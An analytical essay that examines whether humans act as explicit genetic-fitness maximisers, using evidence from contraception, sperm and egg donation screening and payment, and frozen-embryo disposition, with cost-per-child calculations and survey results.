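Monogamy matters because repeated sex with one woman soon adds little to the expected number of pregnancies. Suppose, for illustration, that each act has a 3 per cent chance of leading to conception. A man who has sex a hundred times with one woman over a few months has a 95 per cent chance of making her pregnant, but she can have only one pregnancy in that time. If he has sex ten times with each of ten women, he can expect between two and three pregnancies.

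*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the study with about twenty replies, which ranged from John Hartung's "Pérusse is right" to H. C. Plotkin's "Stretching the theory beyond its limits". Gregory Carey asked what mechanism produced the correlation. Margo Wilson asked whether the adaptation was supposed to be striving for status, status itself, or a bias in what parents teach their children. Pérusse answered that status seeking is a Darwinian adaptation.

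Carey's question is a good one, because the correlation could arise in several ways. Men might seek status to get sex, or they might seek it for its own sake and find that women like them better for it.

Pérusse's "but for" claim is also hard to test. Women who can use contraception may agree to sex that they would refuse if it could make them pregnant, so removing contraception might change how often men had sex as well as how often it led to pregnancy. We therefore can't infer from his figure for potential fertility how many children these men would have had without the pill. The lack of a link between status and number of children isn't universal either. In the Swedish cohort, men from higher-status families had more children, largely because men from poorer families were more likely to have none.

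The study is still useful because it shows why status no longer predicted number of children. Among these men, those with higher status still had more sex, but having more sex no longer meant having more children. We would expect this if people pursue sex and status for their own sake and contraception has changed only how often sex leads to children.

### An old practice

Contraception is much older than the pill, which raises the question of whether it can be a case of evolutionary mismatch. In the Book of Genesis, Judah tells his son Onan to father a child with his brother's widow, and Onan withdraws so that she will not conceive. Greek and Roman medical writers recommended herbal preparations, many probably useless, and men in early modern Europe wore sheaths of linen or animal gut.

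Onan refused to father the child because by custom it would have counted as his brother's heir, though genetically it would have been his own. The people who told this story evidently found it natural that a man might care whose heir a child was and not whose genes it carried, though the story isn't evidence about any actual man.

Withdrawal is still common. UN DESA counted 53 million women who relied on it around 2020, and another 33 million who avoided sex on fertile days. Kantorová and colleagues (2026), in *A global perspective on contemporary trends in the use of withdrawal*, analysed surveys from 1990 to 2020 and found that the two methods' share of contraceptive use fell while their number of users grew. They also identified countries that had reached low fertility since 1970 while relying considerably on these methods.

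Although people have been avoiding conception for thousands of years, selection would have produced resistance to withdrawal only if those who practised it left fewer descendants than their neighbours. Couples who used it to space their children, or to avoid a ninth, may have left no fewer descendants, as the model shows. Withdrawal also fails more often than modern methods do, so even couples who wanted no more children often had them. Only recently have people been able to avoid conception reliably, for decades, with very little trouble.

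The history counts against Wright's suggestion that technology alone upset the old arrangement. Withdrawal interferes with sex at the moment of greatest pleasure, so people who practise it must want quite badly not to have a child. This is true to a lesser degree of every method, since someone who wanted sex and didn't care either way about children would not use contraception. The love of sex explains why couples don't abstain, but they must have another reason for taking precautions, such as money, health, a career or the children they already have.

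Selection may yet make a strong desire for children more common, but only slowly. Daublin, a commenter on the Econlib article, expected people who want more children to be the vast majority within three or four generations, which is too fast. If a tenth of the population wanted large families and had three children each, everyone else had two, and every child turned out like its parents, the first group would still be a minority after five generations. Real children often want something different from their parents, so the change would take much longer.

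### Not yet, no more and never

People use contraception for at least three purposes, and each provides different evidence about their goals. Some want to have a child later, some already have as many as they want, and some never want any.

Postponing births is the weakest evidence. In the Swedish study, cohort members from better-off homes had their first child at 27.2 on average, and those from poorer homes at 25.8. By 2009 the better-off family lines had fewer great-grandchildren for any given number of children, but only because each generation had started later. Goodman and colleagues point out that in a population that is not replacing itself, starting early is no advantage unless it leads to more children in total. A woman who takes the pill until she is 30 and then has three children may have lost little or no fitness.

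The methods people choose suggest that many users want to delay a birth or have finished their families. UN DESA explains that women who want to delay a birth commonly choose the pill or injections because they can stop quickly when they decide to have a child. Women who want no more children are more likely to choose sterilisation or an intra-uterine device. Permanent or long-acting methods are used by 48 per cent of married users but only 20 per cent of unmarried users, most of whom are young. Most of the unmarried users who rely on these methods have been married before.

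In countries where couples prefer sons, the choice of contraception also depends on the sex of the children. Women without a son tend to use reversible methods, and they become much more likely to choose a permanent one once they have as many sons as they want. A couple with three daughters can expect, on average, as many grandchildren as a couple with three sons. If they keep having children until they have a boy, they are pursuing the kind of family their neighbours admire, and any gain in fitness is incidental.

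Stopping at one or two children is better evidence, because the Swedish results make it unlikely that small families make up for having fewer children by leaving more descendants later. But these parents do have children, often at great expense, so they are not indifferent to them, and they would rather have a few who do well than have many.

Sterilisation before having any children is the clearest case. It can't be explained as a trade of quantity for quality, because when n is zero, n × s(n) is zero however good each child's prospects would have been. It is also better evidence of intention than taking the pill. A childless woman of 30 on the pill may be postponing children, and may not know whether she will ever stop taking it, whereas one who has herself sterilised has decided not to have children, at least for the present.

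Some people who choose sterilisation before having children have reasons that a fitness maximiser might share. Pregnancy might kill them, or they might carry a severe hereditary disease. Others might make up the loss by helping relatives, but by Hamilton's rule, giving up two children increases inclusive fitness only if the help lets a sister raise more than four extra. Few childless aunts and uncles can have done that in a country where families average about two children. A healthy person who is sterilised simply because they don't want children is clearly refusing to have direct descendants. Such people are probably a small minority of the sterilised, however, so their choice is much weaker evidence about people in general than about themselves.

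Most people with access to contraception do have children. The children of the Swedish cohort averaged 1.8 children each, or 2.3 among those who had any, so nearly four in five became parents. Many of them were adults by the time the pill was available. Some of these births were surely accidents, but if people loved children only after they arrived, as a strict reading of Wright implies, couples with reliable contraception would seldom choose to stop using it.

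The Econlib article makes a similar complaint about Wright's account. It says that the vast majority of women, and even a majority of men, admit to some degree of "baby fever". It also quotes a series of Biblical passages in which God promises people descendants as numerous as the stars, which would be an odd promise to make to people who didn't want descendants. A commenter, Tracy W, asked why so many people use contraception when they can get it if they have a grand desire for hordes of children. This is a good objection to the claim that people want hordes of children, but it doesn't rule out their wanting two or three.

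Contraception is therefore good evidence that people want sex for its own sake, and fairly good evidence that many parents put their children's prospects, or their own, ahead of the number of their descendants. It doesn't show whether people also want children, or whether they care if those children are genetically theirs. Someone who avoids a pregnancy avoids both passing on genes and raising a child, and it is usually impossible to tell from the choice which of the two they wanted to avoid.

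## Sperm donation: why so few men try

Unlike contraception, sperm donation separates passing on genes from raising a child. A donor can have genetic children whom other people carry, raise and pay for, which is what someone who cared only about genetic descendants would want.

*The Morality of Sperm Donation*, an online essay that recommends donating partly on eugenic grounds, presents this as a sensible division of labour. The recipients want a child so much that they pay heavily for just a chance of having one, so the donor can expect them to look after the child. He also avoids spending the hundreds of thousands of dollars that a middle-class upbringing costs.

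Few men donate sperm, even though banks pay donors. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It says that hardly anyone tries to have as many children as possible through sperm banks. The commenter Martin Randall thought that banks accepted only 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, and that recipients then passed over many of the men they accepted. If so, even a man who badly wanted descendants might be right not to apply.

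### From the online form to the catalogue

*An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men* (Pacey, Pennings and colleagues, 2023) describes how Cryos International, a Danish sperm bank that also recruits in the United States, screens its applicants. A man first fills in an online form. If he passes, he gives a semen sample, which the laboratory freezes and thaws to see whether more than five million sperm per millilitre can still swim. He then answers a detailed questionnaire about his health, habits and family. He is excluded if a close relative has Huntington's disease or if he has ever paid for sex. He then has a medical consultation, a psychological interview, and blood and urine tests, which in 2018 and 2019 covered 46 recessive genetic disorders as well as infections. Once he starts donating, the bank keeps his samples frozen until he has passed further tests, and pays him only when it can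 release them.

Every Danish sperm bank must screen donors for serious genetic conditions and infectious diseases, according to the Danish Patient Safety Authority's *Regulation of sperm donation in Denmark*. If a bank later finds a significantly increased risk that a donor will pass on a genetic disease, it must permanently stop using his sperm.

The UK's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), says in *Donating your sperm* that donors should expect to visit a clinic once a week for three to six months. European Sperm Bank's *Become a sperm donor* describes a heavier commitment of at least four donations a month for at least a year, each after 48 hours without ejaculating. The sociologist Rene Almeling, quoted in *The Morality of Sperm Donation*, said that donors "basically have to schedule their sex lives for a year". But a man who donates once a week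 still has four or five days a week on which he can have sex, so Randall's worry that donors will struggle to find a partner applies mainly to men who donate more often.

Passing the screening does not guarantee a donor any children, because recipients choose from a catalogue. Banks try to anticipate recipients' tastes. In 2001 the California Cryobank took only men who were at least five feet nine inches tall and had a degree or were studying for one. Cryos once turned away redheads because it had more of them than its customers wanted.

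A popular donor eventually reaches a legal limit. In the UK, clinics may use his sperm to create no more than ten families. A July 2026 table of national rules from ESHRE, the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology, gives Denmark's limit as 12 families, but B.T.'s *Europæisk organisation anbefaler fælles grænse for børn per donor* (2026) gives it as 12 pregnancies. Official Danish guidance from 2015, published in the legal database Retsinformation, also counts pregnancies, and only those of women living in Denmark. Cyprus and Malta allow one child per donor.

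These limits apply country by country, so a bank that exports sperm can far exceed them. European Sperm Bank offers Dutch patients donors with an international limit of either 25 or 75 families, according to CNE's *EU states push for cap on cross-border sperm donation*. ESHRE wants the European Union to impose a limit of 50 families per donor and then lower it to 15 or fewer.

A donor at a licensed UK clinic has no legal or financial duties towards the children, but he can't remain anonymous. Most people conceived from sperm donated there since April 2005 can obtain the donor's name, date of birth and last known address when they turn 18. Danish guidance from 2015 lets a donor choose whether to be anonymous, but European Sperm Bank now accepts only men who agree to release their identity. Even where the law still protects a donor's anonymity, a cousin's home DNA test may identify him.

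### How many applicants succeed

Pacey and colleagues followed all 11,712 men who applied to the sperm bank Cryos in 2018 and 2019. The researchers all work for or advise the company, but they had its complete records. The bank obtained usable samples from 444 applicants, or 3.8 per cent. The rate was 6.5 per cent in Denmark and 1.0 per cent in the United States.

Randall's range seems about right. A clinic in Newcastle accepted 3.6 per cent of applicants, and European Sperm Bank says it approves 3 to 5 per cent. A bank in the Chinese province of Henan accepted 23 per cent, but Pacey and colleagues suspect that it counted only men who had already met the basic requirements.

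The 3.8 per cent figure understates the chance that Cryos would accept a determined man, because more applicants dropped out than the bank rejected. The last column of this table gives the percentage who passed each stage, excluding the men who dropped out at that stage and 114 whom the bank put on a waiting list.

| Stage | Men reaching it | Rejected | Dropped out | Passed, of those who stayed |
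|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application form | 11,712 | 1,372 | 4,230 | 81% |
| Semen test | 5,996 | 1,312 | 25 | 78% |
| Medical questionnaire | 4,659 | 1,782 | 2,042 | 32% |
| Medical consultation | 835 | 82 | 12 | 90% |
| Genetic and infection tests | 741 | 135 | 2 | 82% |
| Donation and release | 604 | 40 | 120 | 92% |

Multiplying the percentages in the last column gives about 14 per cent. This would be the chance of being accepted for a man who answered every letter and kept every appointment, if the men who dropped out would have passed as often as the others did. They probably wouldn't have, since some must have given up because they saw that they would fail, so his true chance lies somewhere between 4 and 14 per cent.

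The men who dropped out are also evidence. Of the 4,659 men who had passed the semen test, 44 per cent withdrew or stopped responding when the medical questionnaire arrived. They had applied to donate and had just learned that their sperm was good enough. Pacey and colleagues suggest that some of the Americans may have wanted only a free fertility test, while others may have worried about their health insurance. A further 120 men, a fifth of those Cryos approved to start donating, gave up after approval. Nearly all of those who carried on were successful. An explicit fitness maximiser would hardly have stopped at that stage, though no doubt a few of the men had moved away or fallen ill.

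The claim that few men try to donate needs some qualification in Denmark, where 5,878 men applied to Cryos in those two years. The country has roughly a million men of donating age. If the rate stayed the same, and all the applicants lived in Denmark and applied only once, about 8 per cent of Danish men would apply to this one bank between the ages of 18 and 45. About half of the Danish applicants dropped out, most of them before giving a sample.

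### What an application is worth

Let p be the chance that a bank accepts an applicant and n the number of children born to an accepted donor. An application then produces p × n children on average. Fitness is also an average number of children, so a high chance of rejection matters only because it lowers this average.

The time an applicant can expect to spend for each child is

(S + p × D) / (p × n)

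where S is the number of hours he spends on screening and D the number of hours that an accepted donor spends on donating. Suppose that S is 10, which is probably too high because many men never get beyond the form. Suppose also that D is 72, for 48 visits that take an hour and a half each with the journey. Both numbers are guesses.

The values of p, taken from the Cryos records, are 1 per cent for American applicants, 4 per cent for all applicants, and 14 per cent for a man who never drops out.

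The number of children per donor is harder to establish. The low value of 5 is an assumption based on older British figures in HuffPost UK's *500 UK Sperm Donors Have 6,200 Children Between Them*. Clinics typically treated six women with one donor's sperm, and never used nearly 20 per cent of registered donors. The middle value of 12 is the number of children a donor would have if he reached the Danish limit on families and had one child in each. The high value of 25 is the average that Ole Schou, the director of Cryos, once gave for the bank's donors.

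| Chance of acceptance | 5 children per donor | 12 children per donor | 25 children per donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 children, 214 hours each | 0.12 children, 89 hours each | 0.25 children, 43 hours each |
| 4% | 0.2 children, 64 hours each | 0.5 children, 27 hours each | 1 child, 13 hours each |
| 14% | 0.7 children, 29 hours each | 1.7 children, 12 hours each | 3.5 children, 6 hours each |

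In the worst case, each expected child takes a little over five working weeks, and a new parent can easily spend that long on a baby in its first two months. In the middle case, it takes 27 hours. A man who wants descendants above all else therefore has good reason to apply despite the poor odds.

The table leaves out any effect donating might have on the man's own family. If his girlfriend leaves him over it, he may lose children he would otherwise have had. This loss falls almost entirely on men the bank has accepted, since the others lose only a few hours, so it should be compared with n rather than p × n. Suppose a donor would otherwise have had two children with his girlfriend and now has none. With five donor children, he still has three more children than if he hadn't donated, and with twelve he has ten more.

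A man whom the banks reject could look for recipients privately. In the UK this is much worse for the donor, because outside a licensed clinic he may become the legal father, with the financial responsibility that brings, and he can't opt out even if the mother agrees. Some of the activities involved are also illegal without a licence. Still, a few men have had hundreds of children by combining private donation with donation at several clinics.

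### Limited demand

The calculation holds for one more applicant if everyone else behaves as they do now. It would fail if all men applied, because the number of recipients is limited.

In the UK, donor sperm led to more than 2,800 births in 2019, according to RRM Academy's *Assisted Reproduction Donor Gametes and Surrogacy*. The country has about 12 million men between 18 and 45. If births continued at that rate and were shared equally among these men, each would have less than one hundredth of a child over the 28 years in which he could donate. Most men who don't donate are therefore not giving up the dozen children that a successful donor has. If the country were full of eager donors, it would be reasonable for a randomly chosen man not to donate.

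But few men in the UK donate sperm. According to the HFEA's *Trends in egg, sperm and embryo donation 2020*, the number of new sperm donors on its register rose from around 400 a year in the early 1990s to around 800 in the late 2010s. Foreign donors supplied much of the increase and made up 52 per cent of new registrations in 2020, while the number of new donors based in the UK had stayed at about 400 a year since 2012. Births from donor sperm had more than tripled since 2006. The HFEA's *Key facts and statistics* reports 1,037 new registrations in 2022, up from 841 in 2019, but the number of UK-based donors fell by 11 per cent over the same period.

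A suitable British man who applied today would compete mainly with donors of imported sperm. Clinics could take several hundred more such men each year before low demand became a serious obstacle.

### What the fee shows

Sperm donors receive small sums. UK clinics may pay a donor up to £45 per visit, or more if his expenses were higher, so 26 weekly visits at £45 would bring him £1,170. European Sperm Bank pays 300 Danish kroner, about €40, for each approved donation. It adds compensation for blood tests and a gym membership, and a frequent donor with a clean record can receive up to 6,500 kroner a month. Officially, these sums compensate donors rather than buy their sperm, since Danish law forbids payment for human tissue and UK clinics may cover only reasonable expenses.

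Yudkowsky and Soares are right to treat the direction of payment between sperm banks and donors as evidence. If many suitable men wanted descendants at any price, they would compete for places until they were paying the banks. For example, if a bank needed 50 donors and 500 suitable men would each give £1,000 to be chosen, the bank could auction the places and would have no reason to pay anybody.

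The law may prevent donors from paying sperm banks to accept them. The Danish ban covers both giving and receiving payment, and might well apply here too. But the guidance lets each bank decide whether to offer compensation, so a bank with plenty of willing donors could pay nothing. In the UK, the legal limit on payments seems to keep the fee too low to attract enough donors. According to the BBC's *Sperm donor cash rises by £10 as UK faces shortage*, the increase to £45 was the first since 2011.

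A small number of explicit fitness maximisers would be enough to end the donor shortage. Pacey and colleagues cite a 2008 calculation that the UK needs at least 400 new donors a year. About 400,000 men in the UK turn 18 each year. If one in seven could pass the screening, as in the more hopeful estimate above, about 57,000 of them would be suitable. If one in 140 of those suitable men were an explicit maximiser, they would fill all 400 places without payment. Clinics do pay and are still short of donors, so the real proportion is presumably lower, unless such men don't know about sperm banks.

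The fee paid to sperm donors is strong evidence about explicit maximisers but weak evidence about everyone else. It depends only on men who qualify and who accept both the schedule and the chance that a donor-conceived child will contact them 18 years later. A man with a disqualifying illness does not affect the fee, even if he would give his savings for a genetic child, and neither does a healthy man who would like one but does not think it worth 26 trips to a clinic.

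The same reasoning applies to anonymity. An American donor wrote in 2011 that his bank paid $20 per donation to men who kept their details private and $125 to men who agreed to release them. If donors had been indifferent to contact, the bank probably wouldn't have needed to offer six times as much. But reluctance to be contacted can't be the main reason donors are scarce. In the early 1990s, when British donors could still be anonymous, clinics registered only about as many donors each year as they have recently recruited within the UK. The comparison is crude, since clinics needed fewer donors then.

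### What donors say they want

Earlier research has mostly found that donors are motivated by money, altruism and curiosity about the quality of their own sperm. The HFEA's *Rise of egg and sperm donation ends heartache for thousands* concludes that donors in the UK give largely for altruistic reasons. Randall wondered why someone who wants to help strangers would donate sperm rather than mosquito nets. A likely answer is that people tend to help with problems they have seen up close.

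*Coping with rejection as a sperm donor* (Thirup, Skytte and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 19 Danish men whom Cryos had turned down within the previous year. Most had hoped to help others have a child. Many had needed fertility treatment themselves, had friends who struggled to conceive, or were donor-conceived.

Nine of the 19 also gave passing on their genes as a primary motive. That is many more than we would expect if nobody cared about genetic parenthood, but we can't infer from 19 volunteers out of 188 invited men how common the motive is among donors in general.

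The nine men's motives are more informative than their number. Some had almost given up hope of having children of their own because of their age or lack of a partner. A childless man in his forties thought it would be "kind of nice" if someone came forward in 18 years' time wanting to know where they came from. Another man and his partner did not want to be parents, but he was curious to see how a child of his would turn out and liked the idea of a biological heir searching for him. One or two such children would presumably satisfy either man. A man in his twenties felt a duty to keep the genes for red hair from dying out. He apparently did not know that Cryos had once had too many redheads. He came closest to caring about genes as such, but he cared about them because he wanted to preserve red hair.

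Ten of the 19 were very disappointed when Cryos rejected them, mostly because they had begun to think of themselves as donors or felt that they had fallen short. For 14 of the 19, the effect lasted only days or weeks. The interviewers asked whether the rejection had led to any specific actions. Thirup and colleagues describe five ways the men came to terms with it, such as looking up medical information or thinking about what was going well in their lives, but applying to another bank is not among them. A man set on having descendants would at least have asked a second bank, though many of the men may have assumed that it would also reject them.

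ESHRE summarises a survey that asked 233 active donors in Denmark and the United States about numbers of offspring. In 2020, 48.5 per cent were comfortable with having more than 100 or felt that the number did not matter. This group would include a man trying to maximise his genetic fitness, but also a student who donated for the money and never thought about the children.

The 18.8 per cent who preferred a limit of ten children or fewer are more revealing. These men had already passed the screening and were making the visits, so additional families would have taken hardly any more of their time, yet they still preferred to have fewer genetic children. In an earlier Swedish survey of 88 sperm donors, only 2.6 per cent found an unlimited number acceptable. UK clinics and Cryos both allow a donor to set a lower limit than the rules require, and a donor who does so is turning down descendants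 he could have with little extra effort.

A sperm donor may have a good reason to limit how many children he fathers, since each one may someday want to meet him. ESHRE points out that a donor with very many offspring would find it hard to respond thoughtfully to each of them. This would worry him only if he cares how he treats them. It would hardly matter to a fitness maximiser, because the children would be grown up by then.

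### Why other men stay away

Estimates for men who have never applied are much rougher. *Feasibility of an altruistic sperm donation program in Canada* describes a model based on assumptions rather than survey answers. It starts with the 4.3 million Canadian men aged 21 to 40 and assumes that 25 per cent know that donors are needed, that 15 per cent of those would be willing, and that 3 per cent would come forward. If each percentage is a share of the one before, and 1.3 per cent of the candidates passed the screening, Canada would produce about 63 donors.

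Ignorance probably explains much of why so few men try to donate sperm. Most men have heard of sperm banks, but they may not know that there is a shortage of donors or how many children one donor can have. Even donors may not know how many to expect. A bank told one man in Texas that five children would be a safe estimate, and he later found that some donors had dozens. A man who believed that donating would give him only one or two children might reasonably think it too much trouble. But a man explicitly trying to maximise his genetic fitness would have found out how many children he could have by donating.

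The low odds of being accepted are a less convincing explanation, because men don't seem to know about them. Several of the rejected Danes had assumed Cryos would accept them, and one learned only afterwards that banks turn most applicants away. If men who apply overestimate their chances, those who never apply are unlikely to be deterred by knowing the real odds.

Stigma and partners' objections can reduce a donor's fitness. The American donor who wrote about his experience said that more than one woman had refused to date him because he was a donor. But a single man has no partner to object, and not all partners do. Ten of the 19 Danes had a partner when they spoke to Thirup and colleagues. Pacey and colleagues report that donors who agree to be identifiable are more likely to have a partner than donors who do not, which would be surprising if partners were the main obstacle. However, men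 with tolerant partners may be the ones who apply.

The remaining deterrent is unease about having unknown children. The HFEA warns prospective donors that some people regard meeting the families they helped to create as a privilege, while others are less comfortable with the idea. A man may dislike the thought of a son he can't protect or who might resent him. He may also feel that his child ought to grow up with him. These concerns would not deter a fitness maximiser, because they don't reduce the number of his descendants. Selection may still have produced this unease. In ancestral conditions, children whose fathers took no interest in them were probably less likely to survive, and there was nothing like a clinic that would find them a good home.

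Men could refuse to donate for any of these reasons and still want genetic children. Donating sperm doesn't satisfy a man who wants to raise his own genetic child, because someone else raises any child he fathers. The scarcity of donors is therefore very good evidence that hardly any men are trying to maximise their genetic fitness, but poor evidence that men don't care whether the children they raise are genetically theirs.

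## Egg donation and unused embryos

The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It treats sperm banks and egg banks as one example, but donating eggs is far more demanding than donating sperm. An egg donor injects herself with hormones for about two weeks and then has a minor operation. Pain alone would not deter a fitness maximiser, but a serious danger to her health or fertility might.

Donating also spares a woman more effort than it spares a man. She would otherwise have to carry a child for nine months, give birth, and in most families do much of the work of raising it. An egg donor has a genetic child without any of this, so donating could be worthwhile for her even if it is unpleasant.

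### From screening to payment

A UK clinic first asks a prospective donor about her age, health and medical history in a questionnaire and an interview. According to the HFEA, the clinic is looking for diseases she might pass on and for anything that would make the drugs, sedation or operation unusually dangerous for her.

She then takes daily injections that make her ovaries ripen several eggs at once. Progress Educational Trust's *Egg donation* describes a typical schedule, in which further injections from the fourth or fifth day keep the ovaries from releasing the eggs too early and a last, carefully timed injection starts the release. Doctors monitor her with scans and collect the eggs through the vagina while she is sedated or under a general anaesthetic. The process takes three to four weeks, according to the HFEA's *Egg donation a factsheet*.

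The best-known risk is ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, a reaction to the fertility drugs. About a third of women get it mildly, and in very rare cases it can kill. UK clinics reported 67 severe or critical cases in 2024/25, out of more than 100,000 fertility treatment cycles. Some of those cycles did not stimulate the ovaries, so the risk for women who take the drugs is somewhat higher than this rate. BioNews' *Parliamentary committee investigates egg donation and egg freezing* reports that none of the 67 women was an egg donor. Infection, bleeding and bowel damage are also possible but rare.

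Researchers know less about the long-term health effects of egg donation. The HFEA describes the evidence on breast cancer in egg donors as inconclusive, and most studies of donors' health rely on surveys with no comparison group. In March 2026, a witness to a UK Parliament committee urged the regulator to start following donors for up to ten years.

UK clinics may pay an egg donor up to £985 per cycle, a little less than a sperm donor could receive for 26 weekly visits. Payments elsewhere vary widely (Civio, *Ten European countries pay egg donors anywhere from 250 to 2,000 euros*, 2022). *Egg donors' motivations, experiences, and opinions* (Thaldar, 2020) surveyed 150 women who had donated through a Cape Town agency. The standard payment in South Africa was 7,000 rand, more than half of these women's average monthly earnings.

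### The cost of a genetic child

The number of children a cycle produces depends on how many eggs the clinic collects and how many women share them. One Belgian donor interviewed for *Egg donation in the age of vitrification* remembered 11 eggs from her first cycle and 13 from her second. Another believed the clinic had collected 25, of which 17 were usable and about 11 fertilised. Several Belgian donors said the clinic would divide the eggs into batches of six and give any beyond the first batch to other women.

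Success rates also differ a good deal. *Assisted Reproductive Technologies in Latin America* reports that in 2021, 41.1 per cent of transfers of fresh embryos from fresh donated eggs led to a delivery, compared with 34.8 per cent of transfers of frozen ones. *Stringent Regulations of Oocyte Donation Among Jewish Women in Israel* reports that only 18.2 per cent of transfers at an Israeli clinic led to a live birth, but recipients could try again, and 52.3 per cent of the women who had a transfer eventually had a baby.

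Let H be the hours a donor spends on one cycle, R the number of recipients who share her eggs, and s the chance that each of them has a baby. The time she spends for each genetic child is then

H / (R × s)

Suppose H is 60, a guess meant to cover screening, injections, scans, the operation and a few days of recovery. The low case assumes one recipient and a single transfer at the Israeli rate. The middle case assumes twelve eggs, two recipients and the Latin American rate for fresh embryos. The high case assumes eighteen eggs and three recipients who can each try several times, as in Israel.

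| Case | Recipients | Chance of a baby for each | Children per cycle | Hours per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 18% | 0.18 | 330 |
| Middle | 2 | 41% | 0.82 | 73 |
| High | 3 | 52% | 1.57 | 38 |

In the middle case, an egg donor spends nearly three times as many hours per genetic child as a sperm donor does in the middle case of the earlier table. But it is more useful to compare donating eggs with having a child herself. Even in the low case, donation takes about eight working weeks per child, while pregnancy alone lasts nearly forty weeks.

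The medical risk is also small when measured by the expected number of children lost. If a woman would otherwise have m children later in life, and a cycle has a chance q of preventing all of them, donating raises her expected number of children as long as the cycle produces more than q × m children on average. If m is 2, q would have to exceed 9 per cent to cancel the gain in the low case, and 41 per cent in the middle case. Severe or critical hyperstimulation occurs in less than 0.1 per cent of UK cycles, so it could not cancel the gain even if every case left the woman unable to have children. In Thaldar's survey, 5 per cent of donors reported medical complications of some kind, which is still well below 9 per cent.

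A woman can have only a limited number of children through egg donation, because every few eggs require another round of injections and another operation. South African law allows six children per donor, and in the middle case a woman would need seven or eight cycles to reach that limit. A successful sperm donor can have dozens of children. Still, a woman who would otherwise have two children could more than double that number with three donation cycles.

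A woman explicitly trying to maximise her genetic fitness would therefore look for a clinic that would accept her. Other women's failure to donate, like other men's, is much weaker evidence of what they want, and the operation to retrieve the eggs gives them a further reason to refuse.

Egg donation is not rare in Spain. *Psychological Experiences and Motivations of Oocyte Donors in Spain* puts the number of babies born there from donated eggs in 2022 at 7,882, which is about one in forty of all babies born in the country that year.

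### What egg donors want

The largest European survey of egg donors gives little sign that any of them donate because they want descendants, although donating can raise a woman's fitness considerably. In *Reasons for donation among oocyte donors in 11 European countries*, Pennings, Shenfield and colleagues surveyed 1,423 donors at 60 clinics in 2011 and 2012. They sorted the donors' reasons into five groups: altruism, money, both, the donor's own fertility treatment, and treatment combined with altruism. The donors who mentioned treatment were mostly patients who shared their eggs, and they were especially common in the UK and Poland, where patients pay for most of their IVF themselves.

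Younger donors were more likely to be motivated by money and better-educated ones by altruism. Spain had by far the most donors, but it did not offer the highest payment or have the highest share who donated for money, so payment alone does not explain the number of donors. Pennings and colleagues warn that some women may have given the answers they thought sounded best.

None of the five groups is a wish for genetic descendants, though such a wish might not have received its own group if few donors mentioned it. Thaldar asked donors about this wish directly. Of those who answered, 95 per cent rated helping infertile women as an important or very important reason to donate, 15 per cent said the same of earning money, and 8 per cent, or ten women, said the same of passing on their genes. Yet more than 90 per cent agreed strongly or moderately that they had good genes.

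The low figure for money is harder to believe. Two-thirds of the donors admitted that money was at least slightly important, and on average they thought a fair payment would be about 60 per cent higher. *Oocyte donors' motivations for donation and expectations about post-donation contact* (Fusco, Ballhysa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that helping others was the main motive in 13 and money in seven. In one study from Kazakhstan, 80 per cent of 51 donors gave money as their main reason. Some Nigerian donors planned to spend the money on a sick parent's medical bills or on providing for their families.

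Fusco and colleagues found few other mentions of genes, although some donors in a Belgian study also wanted to pass theirs on. Finnish donors recognised the genetic tie but did not think of themselves as parents. They said that pregnancy and upbringing make a family.

In one Canadian study, 14 of 15 women who donated eggs to someone they knew said they would not donate to a stranger. A donor is related to the child by one-half whoever raises it, so a woman trying to maximise her genetic fitness would welcome the chance to donate to strangers too. These women evidently wanted a particular sister or friend to have a child.

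The donors in Thaldar's survey had donated 2.48 times on average, which would give each about two genetic children by the middle estimate above. They may have raised their fitness a great deal while mainly wanting to help someone or earn money.

### Embryos already in the freezer

In IVF, a clinic fertilises eggs in a laboratory and places one or more of the resulting embryos in the woman's womb. It often freezes the rest in case she needs another attempt, and many couples still have frozen embryos when their families are complete. *Surplus embryo donation* (Gilbar and Tamir, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 620,000 frozen embryos in the United States. A couple can donate their spare embryos to another couple, and any resulting child will be as closely related to the genetic parents as the children they are raising.

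The genetic parents have already gone through the injections and the operation, so donation requires little more of them. It may even save them money, since American clinics typically charge $350 to $1,000 a year for storage. Four spare embryos, transferred one at a time, would produce about 1.4 children on average at the Latin American rate for frozen embryos, or 0.7 at the Israeli rate. Those rates come from the eggs of young donors, so embryos from older patients may do worse. Even so, a couple with two children could add substantially to their descendants by signing some forms and perhaps taking a few tests.

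For *Embryo donation* (2019), Zimon, Shepard and colleagues wrote to 1,053 patients of Boston IVF, a large fertility practice, who had kept embryos in storage for at least a year. Only 224 replied. Nearly all were women, and 95 per cent were already parents. Respondents could agree with more than one option.

| What to do with the embryos | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Store for future attempts | 82% | 15% |
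| Keep and decide later | 79% | 12% |
| Donate to research | 29% | 37% |
| Discard | 14% | 66% |
| Donate to another family | 13% | 62% |

In *Trends in Embryo Disposition in the Era of PGT-A*, Huttler, Duvall and colleagues used clinic records from the same practice to count 11,728 usable embryos that patients discarded or donated between January 2014 and September 2024. All were of high quality, and none had failed a genetic test. Patients discarded 10,988, or about 94 per cent, and donated the other 740. Only about a fifth of the donations went to other patients. If those donations contained the average number of embryos, about 150 embryos, little more than 1 per cent of the total, had a chance of becoming children in other families.

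Even at the Israeli success rate, the discarded embryos could have produced about 2,000 children. There might not have been recipients for all the embryos, but Zimon and colleagues say that demand exceeds supply, so most couples could probably have given theirs away. About 46,000 embryos remained in storage, and nobody knows yet what their owners will do with them.

### "My genetic child"

These patients refused to donate their embryos even though they had gone to great trouble to have children themselves. Zimon and colleagues found that 73 per cent were uncomfortable with someone else raising their genetic child, although 78 per cent agreed that donating was a way to help another couple. The questionnaire's wording suggested the idea of a "genetic child", but patients also expressed it in their own words. One wrote of her embryo, "I view it as my child and I'd want to raise it." Another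 thought donation would be unfair to her daughter, who would have a sibling in another family.

Anne Drapkin Lyerly, an obstetrician and bioethicist at Duke University, found much the same in a survey of more than 1,000 patients across several American clinics. Gilbar and Tamir report that 59 per cent were very unlikely to donate embryos to others for reproduction and 7 per cent were very likely to. Their reasons included not wanting someone else to raise their genetic child and feeling responsible for the welfare of any resulting child. In Duke Health's *Largest Study of Fertility Patients Shows Concerns about Embryo Disposition*, Lyerly says that many patients feel they must do what they can to prevent an embryo from becoming a child.

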